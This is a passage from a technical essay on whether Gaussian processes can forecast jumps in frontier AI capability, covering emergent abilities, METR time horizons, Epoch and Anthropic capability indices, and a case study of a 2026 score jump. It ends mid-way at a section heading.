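Researchers argued about this effect in the early 2020s under the name "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of the paper's examples, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems and larger versions did much better.

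Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Many of the tests gave no credit unless the whole answer was right. When they measured how many digits of a sum were wrong, GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually with size. With enough test questions, they also detected small improvements in models that had seemed to score zero.

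The reply explains why the scores jumped, but the jumps still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program that fails at step 49 may be useless. People who use AI often care about the whole task, and its success rate can rise suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a forecaster may be able to see the rise coming by tracking a more gradual measure.

Even a Gaussian process with a very smooth kernel can predict a sharp rise in success rate if a forecaster fits it to ability and then converts each forecast into a success rate with the formula above. The same process fitted directly to the success rates of models 1 and 2, which are both near zero, would predict little change. The first approach requires knowing how difficult the task is, which is hard to estimate while every model still fails.

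### Capability has no natural scale

The choice of scale also affects the broad indices. Critics of both the ECI and the time horizon argued in 2026 that AI capability has no natural scale. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on how people chose to measure capability.

Whether an advance looks like a jump can depend on the scale. If the time horizon doubles at a constant rate, each doubling is the largest increase so far in hours, but the same size as every other doubling on a log scale. Both scales are valid, but a Gaussian process fitted to hours would make ever-larger forecast errors.

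The ECI has a similar problem, because the spacing between its scores comes from an assumed S-shaped curve. Under that curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark requires as much extra capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. A slightly different curve might fit the benchmark results about as well but give different spacing.

A task's difficulty for AI models may not rise by the same amount each time the human time doubles, as METR's method assumes it does. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 30-minute task was not much harder for AI models than a 2-minute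 one. Difficulty rose far less from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

At least part of the acceleration in 2024 may come from the tasks used to measure it. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 57 minutes in February 2025. That is three and a half doublings in nine months, or one every 82 days. But about two and a half of those doublings were between 5 and 30 minutes, where a longer horizon requires little extra ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially over the whole record.

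The ECI does not use human task times, but it could have a related flaw that would weaken it as independent confirmation. Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If these separate reasoning models more sharply than older benchmarks separated older models, and the index does not fully correct for this, steady progress would look like acceleration. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark, shows no acceleration, which is consistent with both this explanation and Epoch AI's.

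But it probably doesn't explain the whole break. In December 2024, Google's non-reasoning Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135.2 on the ECI, and six days later o1 scored 142.7. The industry as a whole cannot have advanced much in six days, so the 7.5-point gap must come mainly from differences between the two models. The benchmarks may exaggerate the gap, but reasoning training clearly improved performance a lot on the tasks they cover.

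Changing the scale used to measure capability can straighten a bend in the trend or create one. A continuous conversion between scales can't break a continuous curve, but it can make a change look like a jump if the conversion is steep between two measurements. A jump that appears on several scales, with different tasks, is therefore much better evidence of a real jump in capability than a large jump on one scale.

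Measures based on real work may show yet another trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the trend, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. Benchmarks may therefore overstate the pace of progress as well as its level.

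### A test that went from no successes to no failures

A recent example of a sudden change on a single task comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that AI models try to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which also rose above the earlier trend on Anthropic's index, became the first model to complete a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

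OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The tests had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

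On a chart of success rates, this is a jump from 0% to 100% between two generations of models, but the true rates may have changed by less. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could have been as high as 22%, since a model with that rate would fail all 12 attempts 5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's true rate could have been as low as 76%, since a model with that rate would succeed in 11 out of 11 attempts, also 5% of the time. In the 50-step example, moving from 22% to 76% takes 1.7 units of ability, less than the gain from two ordinary releases.

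That is the smallest change that fits the results comfortably. The results set no upper limit on the change, because a model that always fails could be just short of success or far from it. AISI regards the results as evidence of a rapid advance in cyber capability since April, and both Astra models found attack routes that nobody had planted. But we can't tell from the success rates alone whether ability jumped or kept rising steadily past the difficulty of this network. A record of how far each earlier model got before it failed would be much more informative, and might also have allowed a smooth forecasting model to predict the first success.

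## Does AI capability data meet the conditions under which the method works for epidemics?

AI capability data meets few of those conditions. The successful epidemic forecasts used frequent readings, and usually either many past seasons or a model of how the disease spreads. A record of the best AI models has only a dozen or so readings from a single history, and nobody knows what would eventually limit the growth in capability. The main advantage of the AI data is that, on a log scale, the trend so far has been large compared with the measurement error.

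| | Epidemics | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 30 to about 20,000 in the studies above | About 10 to 20 record-setting models per series |
| Spacing | Daily, weekly or monthly | Whenever a company releases a model |
| Noise | Missed infections and late reports | Often a factor of two either way, and more near a test's ceiling |
| Past cycles | Up to 19 seasons | None |
| Limit on growth | People left to infect | Unknown |

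### A short record of one history

METR reports that the original version of its time horizon data covered 33 models, 17 of which were state of the art when they came out. Of the 14 models in the January 2026 update, 11 had been state of the art.

The number of length-scales the data span matters more than the number of readings, because a forecaster learns how a curve moves by seeing it move many times. METR's record from 2019 to 2025 spans about seven length-scales, using the one-year length-scale from the earlier examples. San Juan's 19 dengue seasons span more than 120, using a length-scale of eight weeks.

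Using several AI series at once helps less than their number suggests, because they mostly measure the same companies' models over the same years, much as Turkey's 81 provinces all went through the same two summers. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public evidence on 62 AI systems. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's time horizon work. Costa calculates that this is about as diverse as 1.85 equally represented sources, and warns that repeated results from one programme are not independent replications.

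A Gaussian process can handle unevenly spaced readings, but its formulas assume that the timing of the readings does not depend on the scores. AI companies choose when to release their models, which can break this assumption. If a company holds a model back until it beats a rival's, we can infer something about its score from the release date alone.

METR (2026) puts the usual error in a horizon estimate at about a factor of two in each direction, or one doubling. Between GPT-2 and the best public models of November 2026, the horizon doubled about 15 times, so the long-run slope is fairly clear. But from one record-holder to the next, the horizon has typically grown by about half a doubling, which is less than the error. A forecaster can therefore be confident about the trend over several years without knowing whether it changed last month.

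Changes to the test, like the one that steepened METR's trend in January 2026, add a further error, which doesn't average out. Costa compared seven models' horizons on the old and new versions of METR's tasks and found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A forecaster therefore has to convert the old readings before combining them with new ones. Costa estimates that about 31 models would have to be tested on both versions to detect a 10% distortion reliably.

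The last row of the table is the hardest to fix. An epidemic can't infect more people than the population contains, and a modeller knows that number before the first case. For AI, any ceiling has to be estimated from the curve itself. METR gives this as a reason not to fit an S-shaped curve to the horizon, since small differences in the early data can lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

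Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, might partly fill the gap, because companies plan it in advance and it affects capability. But only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's audit had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. Developers of closed models often don't disclose their compute. Compute is easier to estimate for open-weight models, but METR had not published horizons for any of those in the sample.

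### A record that never falls

Forecasters usually care about the best AI model available, so they plot a running maximum. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as part of the frontier if no earlier model scored higher. The resulting series stays flat between records and rises in a step when a better model comes out.

A standard Gaussian process gets both features wrong. For example, it could use the squared exponential kernel from the earlier examples, with α equal to two doublings and β equal to one year, around a trend that doubles every seven months. The slope of the curve would then average 1.7 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 2. It would be negative about 20% of the time, which would mean the best AI was getting worse.

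The flat stretches can also distort the forecast. If a forecaster enters the current record once a day and it stands for four months, the Gaussian process treats one measurement as 120 independent ones, and its estimate of the error shrinks by a factor of 11. Each AI model should therefore enter the data only once, on its release date. Even then, a smooth curve through those points is above the standing record between one record and the next. If a new record comes every four months and each is one doubling above the last, the gap averages half a doubling.

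Keeping only record-setting models favors measurements that are too high by chance. If three equally capable models each have an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the highest reading will be about 0.42 doublings too high on average, which makes the horizon look a third longer than it is. METR's errors are partly shared between models, so the real bias is probably smaller. A running maximum also discards evidence. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours in early 2026, but its estimates for three other leading models released in February and March were about six hours. Those lower estimates would help in judging whether 12 hours was a fluke.

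Monotonic Gaussian processes solve the problem of falling curves. If a kernel's curves are smooth enough to have a slope, the slope is also a Gaussian process, and the slopes and heights are jointly normal. A forecaster can choose a grid of dates and keep only the curves whose slope is positive at every date. The resulting distribution is no longer normal, so a computer has to approximate it, usually by sampling. This approach doesn't work with the Matérn 1/2 kernel, because its curves have no slope and practically all of them fall somewhere in any interval.

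Another version models the logarithm of the slope as a Gaussian process g and adds up the slope over time:

f(t) = f(0) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(g(u)) du

The exponential is always positive, so the curve always rises. It also makes changes in the rate of progress proportional, so the rate is as likely to double as to halve.

Neither version helps much with forecasting jumps. In the example above, the squared exponential assigns a probability of about 20% to a fall over the next two months. Requiring monotonicity rules out those outcomes and makes each of the others about 1.24 times as likely, so a jump with a probability of one in a billion still has a probability of roughly one in a billion.

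Simulation is probably a better way to handle the steps. The forecaster fits an ordinary Gaussian process to the scores of all the leading models, simulates future releases and their scores, and takes the running maximum of each simulated future. The dengue forecasters similarly simulated whole seasons to find the peak week. The simulated records rise in steps and can't fall, and the fit still uses scores below the record.

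### Noise near the top of a test

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from roughly 6 to 98 hours. It then found that a penalty term in its curve fitting had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow, which inflated the horizon estimates for the strongest models. METR's (2026) analysis of its modelling assumptions gives a corrected estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes. The interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is still very wide.

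The errors grow as models approach the longest tasks in the test, and they grow faster on the upper side. Measured in doublings, the 95% intervals are:

| Model | Time horizon | Distance to lower limit | Distance to upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 1.2 | 2.5 |

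According to METR's fitted curve, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks, which is its time horizon, and an 80% success rate on tasks of about 70 minutes. On that curve, doubling the length of a task near the horizon lowers the success rate by only about 10 percentage points, so a 10-point error in the success rate on long tasks changes the estimated horizon by roughly a factor of two. The test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If a model always solves half of all such tasks and never solves the rest, its success rate on a random sample of 31 has a standard error of 9 points. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and estimated how long the others would take.

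When a model is near the ceiling of the task suite, even easy tasks affect its estimated horizon. METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Better results lowered the estimate because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve and lengthening the horizon. Using only METR's private tasks cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this excluded a handful of public tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did unusually well.

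A Gaussian process can allow for this by giving each reading its own noise variance, as in the formula from She et al. Suppose the model's forecast has a standard deviation of half a doubling, and the new reading is one doubling higher than forecast. The estimate moves up by 0.65 doublings if the reading's error is as small as o3's, but by only 0.22 if it is as large as Claude Opus 4.6's. A real jump past the top of the test would therefore barely move the forecast.

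The intervals are lopsided, so normal noise understates the chance that the true horizon is much longer than the estimate. A skewed error distribution would fit better, but the exact formulas would no longer apply. The readings also share errors. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human task times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in the same direction. A forecaster can include shared errors by adding covariances between the readings' errors. Otherwise the model will treat readings with a common bias as independent evidence.

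### Thousands of training curves

The improvement of a single model during training is one kind of AI progress that Gaussian processes already forecast quite well. Engineers often train many versions of a network with different settings, and they can save money by stopping the unpromising ones early. To do so, they have to predict a run's final accuracy from its first few epochs (passes through the training data).

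Swersky, Snoek and Adams proposed freeze-thaw Bayesian optimisation for this in 2014. It pauses runs that look unpromising and resumes them if the forecasts change. Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, describe its kernel as a mixture of exponentials. The kernel averages over decaying curves of many different speeds, which gives

k(a,b) = (c / (a + b + c))ᵈ

where a and b are now stages of training, and c and d are positive parameters. The covariance depends on the sum of a and b, not on the gap between them, so the kernel isn't stationary. With c = d = 1, the variance falls from 1 at the start to 0.048 after ten epochs. The curves move quickly at first and then level off, as training curves usually do.

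The latent Kronecker Gaussian process, a method from 2025, models all the runs together. It multiplies a kernel for the settings by a kernel for training progress, so data from one run can inform predictions for runs with similar settings. For 2,000 settings and 50 epochs, the computer can work with a 2,000 by 2,000 table and a 50 by 50 table instead of the full 100,000 by 100,000 covariance table. The method treats unfinished runs as gaps in a complete grid.

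Empirical Gaussian processes go further and do without a hand-picked kernel. Given S past curves f₁ to f_S, Lin and colleagues estimate the mean and the kernel directly:

m(t) = (1/S) Σ fᵢ(t)

k(a,b) = (1/S) Σ (fᵢ(a) − m(a))(fᵢ(b) − m(b))

If past runs that were ahead after five epochs usually finished ahead, the estimated covariance between performance at five epochs and final performance is high, and the forecast uses it. When some past curves are incomplete, the method fills in the gaps using its current estimates of the mean and kernel, re-estimates both, and repeats.

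Lin and colleagues tested this on training curves from 35 datasets, with 2,000 settings for each. They set aside 1,000 curves per dataset for testing and trained their method on the rest, 40% of which they cut short to imitate runs that had stopped early. The method beat power-law curves, a neural network built for the task and a forecast of no further change. Its advantage was largest when only a small part of the curve was available, and its accuracy kept improving as they added more past curves.

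They also ran 16 methods on 97 forecasting datasets from areas such as energy, sales and healthcare. The empirical version had an average rank of 7.6. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel averaged 12.4, behind simply repeating the last season (9.7) and barely ahead of repeating the last value (13.1). Most of the improvement over an ordinary Gaussian process therefore came from learning a better prior from past data.

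Frontier AI has only one past curve (S = 1), so the estimated mean is that curve and the estimated covariance is zero everywhere, which leaves the model with no uncertainty. With two curves, every difference from the mean is a multiple of half the gap between them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may perform poorly when historical data are scarce, and that the forecaster then needs stronger assumptions.

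Calendar dates create a further difficulty. Every training run passes through epoch 40, so old runs show what tends to happen there, but there is no past data on what happens to AI in 2028. Far from any past data, the method falls back on an ordinary kernel that the forecaster has chosen, so the forecaster would again have to guess how smooth progress is.

For some datasets that consist of a single series, Lin and colleagues make up for the shortage of histories by cutting the series into overlapping windows and treating each window as a separate history. This worked on 80 years of stock prices and 35 years of carbon dioxide readings. It assumes that the series behaves in much the same way throughout, which is in doubt when forecasting a takeoff. Seven years of AI progress would give about 30 two-year windows if each started two months after the last, but only three that don't overlap.

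Even thousands of AI histories would not solve the problem of jumps. Lin and colleagues prove that their model approaches the best Gaussian approximation to the real process as the number of past curves grows. If the real process sometimes jumps, that approximation can have the right covariances and still give large jumps far too low a probability, as in the telegraph signal example.

### What forecasters use instead

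No published forecast of frontier AI capability over time appears to use a Gaussian process. Epoch AI's eight candidate curves did not include one. The most closely related papers use the method for other purposes. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) fits a Gaussian process to one AI model's scores across different kinds of task to choose which task to test next. It assumes that performance varies smoothly between similar skills, and it does not model change over time. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (2024) forecasts computers' benchmark scores. It models the trend over time with a separate formula and uses a Gaussian process to predict, from a computer's specifications, how far its score will be from that trend.

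Forecasters of advanced AI mostly rely on expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolated trends. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these methods for the research organisation RAND. It concludes that too few forecasts have come due to show which methods are well calibrated, and recommends monitoring systems that can detect discontinuities instead of only extrapolating trends.

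Ho and colleagues forecast AI capability by drawing a straight line through the scores of models that were state of the art at release and extending it for three years. This gave a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this a naive forecast and note that AI could speed up its own development.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested several extrapolation methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks, forecasting past results from still earlier ones. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and forecast each group from all the earlier ones, much as in Epoch AI's comparison. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute, using an S-shaped curve. Others first predicted a model's general ability with a straight line, then converted ability into a score with an S-shaped curve.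 The measure of ability was either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models.

The typical errors for frontier models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect benchmark score, were:

| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
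| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method used release date and PC-1 and had a typical error of about 8 percentage points. For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues instead used release date and Elo, because almost all public frontier models had Elo ratings. They predicted that by January 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, or 54% with only a simple set of tools. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was fairly close but slightly too optimistic.

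These backtests are weak evidence about sudden change. Some of the test periods were only two months long, and each contained few frontier models. Nearly all the data predated reasoning models, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that the new training methods might make progress faster than they had forecast. The shortage of data is clearest in their forecast for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research for which they had scores from only eight frontier models. Their 95% interval for when AI would match human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

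A Gaussian process could replace the straight line in the first step of the two-step method, leaving the S-shaped curve unchanged. Forecasters could then run the same backtest on both versions. But each test period has so few frontier models that the Gaussian process would have to predict much better than the line before anyone could rule out luck.

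## What would a Gaussian process have forecast before Claude Mythos Preview?

A Gaussian process fitted to Anthropic's earlier models would have forecast a score about 5.8 points lower than the one Claude Mythos Preview got in April 2026. Under reasonable assumptions about error, the forecast probability of a score that high would have been roughly 0.1% to 0.3%. Later models kept the gain without another jump as large, so a forecaster who expected progress to continue at that pace could have missed by even more.

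### The size of the surprise

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, scored 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and scored only 1.0 point above it.

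If the Gaussian process uses this line as its mean function, and Opus 4.6 was close to the line, the central forecast for April is also close to the line, whatever the kernel. The probability of a score 5.8 points higher then depends on the standard deviation of the forecast and the shape of its tail:

| Assumed standard deviation | Size of the miss, in SDs | Chance, normal | Chance, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
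| 1 point | 5.8 | 3 in 1 billion | 0.2% |
| 1.5 points | 3.9 | 1 in 18,000 | 0.9% |
| 2 points | 2.9 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 3 points | 1.9 | 2.7% | 6% |

These standard deviations are assumed, not fitted. The last column uses a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. Switching from the normal to the Student-t makes the jump more than 600,000 times as likely when the standard deviation is 1 point, but only slightly more than twice as likely when it is 3 points.

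Part of that increase comes from a wider forecast. The column uses the assumed standard deviation as the Student-t's scale, but this distribution's true standard deviation is 1.41 times its scale. With the true standard deviations set to 1 and 2 points, the chances are 0.06% and 0.7%.

### What the standard deviation depends on

A standard deviation of one point is probably too small. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gives Mythos Preview a score of 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points from measurement alone. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough for a model at this level, which makes its score less certain.

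The true error may be larger still. Anthropic calculates the interval by refitting the index 100 times, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two samples share most of their benchmarks, so the refits agree more closely than fits to new sets of benchmarks would. If the benchmarks were independent, the spread of the refits would be only half the usual standard error.

But models share some of the error, and shared error has less effect on a model's distance from the trend. When Anthropic recalculated the index in September, Mythos 5's score fell by 1.8 points and Claude Opus 5's by 1.4, so the gap between them changed by less than half a point.

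The position of the trend line is also uncertain. If the eight models were evenly spaced over two years and typically fell about one point from the line, the line's height two months after the last of them would be uncertain by about 0.7 points. True capability may also vary around the line. If α = 2 points, β = 1 year and Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, this variation adds a standard deviation over two months of 0.3 points under the squared exponential kernel and 1.1 points under Matérn 1/2.

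Since independent variances add, the total standard deviation is 1.9 points with the smooth kernel and 2.1 with the rough one. The chance of the jump is 0.1% with the smooth kernel and 0.3% with the rough one. In the earlier example without measurement error, the same change of kernel made a two-month jump tens of millions of times as likely. Here it matters much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from measurement error.

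A forecaster who must estimate the scatter from the same eight models has another reason to distrust the normal tail. If an ordinary regression estimates the scatter at one point, the forecast has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and a normal distribution puts the odds of the jump at about 1 in 770,000. The correct distribution for so few data is a Student-t with six degrees of freedom, which puts the odds at 1 in 600.

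People also singled out Mythos Preview because its score was unusual. If each release has a 0.2% chance of scoring this far above the trend, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of ten releases will.

Given Mythos Preview's score, the same Gaussian process would have treated most of the 5.8-point surprise as error. It would have raised its estimate of the model's true capability by only about 1 point with the squared exponential kernel and about 2 with Matérn 1/2. To a forecaster who put both models into one series, Opus 4.7's later score near the old line would have seemed to confirm that the high score was a fluke.

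### The jump in cyber capability

Mythos Preview was further ahead in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, using a modified version of the ECI method. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

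The lower half of the interval gives a standard deviation of 2.4 months, which makes seven months about 2.9 standard deviations. That is almost the same as the AECI result with a standard deviation of 2 points. The two results are not independent, because both indices include tests of the same model's programming skill, but most of the cyber benchmarks came from outside Anthropic.

The size of Mythos Preview's lead depended on which version people tested and which benchmarks they used. An early checkpoint was about level with GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many older benchmarks, so the gap became clear only after researchers published harder ones.

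In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 depends heavily on the test. On CyberGym, which measures how often a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 73%. On a test of turning crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, the success rates were 71% and 1%. The second gap is about nine times as large as the first on the log-odds scale, which the ECI's S-shaped curve uses. Mythos Preview would hardly have looked like a jump to someone using a Gaussian process fitted only to CyberGym scores.

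Counts of real vulnerabilities also rose steeply, but they are weaker evidence about capability because more searching can also raise them. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI points out that spending on the search rose at the same time, since Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million of free use. In the heavily checked curl code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability.

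### Mistaking a jump for a new pace

A forecaster who trusted the April score completely could have made the opposite error. Anthropic tested for acceleration by fitting one line before a break and another after it, placing the break at each of the last three models before Mythos Preview. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one. It rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

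The range is so wide because the test divides the same jump by different lengths of time. Suppose the underlying pace stays at 13.6 points a year and one model lands 5.8 points above the line. A straight line drawn to that model from a point on the trend T years earlier is steeper than the trend by a factor of

1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × T)

With the break at Opus 4.6, T is 61 days and the factor is 3.6. With the break at Opus 4.5, T is 134 days and the factor is 2.2. Anthropic's ratios differ somewhat because it fitted the lines to all the points and used an earlier version of the scores. But a one-off jump with no change of pace can produce ratios of about this size.

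The results also depend on the release date. If Anthropic had released the same model a month later, it would have been 4.7 points above the line, and the ratio with the break at Opus 4.6 would have fallen from 3.6 to 2.4. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

One commentator worked through this scenario while calling it unlikely. At the steepest slope, the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview equaled 8.6 months of ordinary progress, or nearly three doublings of METR's time horizon. That would have raised the horizon from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87. Seven more doublings, at one a month, would have raised it to about 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, more than five years of full-time work.

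In November 2026, METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, about 400 times lower than the forecast. About two doublings of this error would have occurred even without assuming an acceleration. If the horizon had started at 12 hours in February and kept doubling every 89 days, the doubling time METR estimated for the period since 2024, it would have reached about 110 hours by late November. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, and METR had changed to harder tasks. The other six or seven doublings came from treating one high score as a new rate of progress.

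### Where the later models fell

The first real test of the competing forecasts was Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June, 63 days after Mythos Preview. The table shows what each reading of the April jump implied for its score:

| Interpretation of the jump | Forecast for Mythos 5 | Forecast minus actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Fluke, so the frontier returns to the old line | 155.5 | −5.8 |
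| Level jump, then the old pace | 161.3 | 0.0 |
| New pace of 28.8 points a year | 163.9 | +2.6 |
| New pace of 67.4 points a year | 170.5 | +9.3 |

The actual score was 161.3, with a 95% interval from 157.3 to 165.4. Given that uncertainty, the close match with the level-jump forecast is partly luck. The result is still strong evidence against both a return to the old line and the steepest slope, but it does not rule out the milder acceleration.

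A Gaussian process with a fixed trend line would have done poorly on this test, forecasting a score of only about 156 or 157. The random walk with drift described earlier would have done very well because it would have kept the April gain.

The later scores also favour a level jump. Opus 5, released in July, scored 162.1, which Anthropic considers statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's score. In September, Anthropic recalculated the index and scored Claude Mythos 5.1 at 162.0 and Mythos 5 at 159.5. That gain of 2.5 points over about three months is slightly less than the old pace would have produced, while a pace of 28.8 points a year would have produced about seven to nine.

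Anthropic still called the evidence inconclusive in July, but in September it concluded that the jump was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". The change of view seems justified, though all these scores come from Anthropic's own index and have wide intervals.

### What caused it?

The simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview is a larger model. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that it scored above the trend because Anthropic had worked out how to train a bigger model usefully. He thinks the score fits the trend after adjusting for size, but that the ability to increase size was itself a break. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, he takes Opus 4.7's place on the old trend line as further support. A general speed-up across new Anthropic models should have put Opus 4.7 well above the line too.

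Opus 4.8 was also on the line, but Opus 5 was well above it and matched Mythos 5. Size therefore can't be the whole explanation unless Opus 5 was also larger than its predecessors. Perhaps the advance behind Mythos Preview took a few months to reach the smaller models. Anthropic attributes the jump to human research and keeps the details secret, so the advance may well have been a better way to train large models.

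The developer chooses a model's size in advance. A Gaussian process that took size as well as date as inputs might therefore have predicted much of the jump, just as separate counts for each variant can predict a turn in an epidemic. Outside forecasters would have needed to know the size before the release.

A second explanation is that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify and concluded that AI models had not helped them significantly. In a survey, its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also needs computing power. Doubling the pace, by its estimate, would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

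That last estimate is open to dispute. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's figures imply that a fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress by only about 30%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the speed-up from the same gain at about 75%. On his figure, a gain of less than sixfold would double the pace.

Any help from Mythos Preview could only speed up work on its successors, so the argument concerns those models more than the jump itself. If gains were compounding, Mythos 5 should have landed even further above the old trend line, but it did not. METR tested Mythos 5 before its release and found the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement", though its tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR's finding is useful outside support because Anthropic has a stake in the answer, since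 its safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration due to AI as a risk threshold.

The third explanation is that Anthropic's internal benchmarks exaggerated the jump. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. However, the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 fell only slightly, from about 4.5 points in April to 4.2 in May, when Anthropic calculated it from just 11 evaluations. The benchmarks would have to favour Mythos Preview fairly consistently to produce this result. Epoch AI's cyber index also shows a large lead for Mythos Preview.

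The jump looks much smaller when measured against the whole industry. Mowshowitz reports that Ramez Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to the public ECI and found a break in Anthropic's trend but no acceleration at the overall frontier. Earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's, and Mythos Preview scored slightly higher than OpenAI's. Greenblatt doubts that the conversion means much. Mowshowitz accepts it but thinks Claude models should be compared with earlier Claude models, because they tend to share weaknesses on these benchmarks.

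The public ECI gives Naam some support. In June, Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, beat the previous ECI record by at most 3.2 points. Rivals had two extra months to improve before its release, which may have hidden part of the jump. Even so, a Gaussian process fitted to the best models from all companies would probably have assigned the jump a much higher probability than one fitted to Anthropic's models alone.

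## Can a Gaussian process be changed to allow for jumps?

Statisticians can adapt a Gaussian process to jumps in several ways, but most help only after a jump has happened. They let the model discard outdated readings, widen its intervals or restart from a new level. To forecast a jump, a model also needs a rate of jumps and a distribution of their sizes. The smooth stretches of a record put an upper limit on the rate but contain no information about the sizes.

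### Writing a break into the kernel

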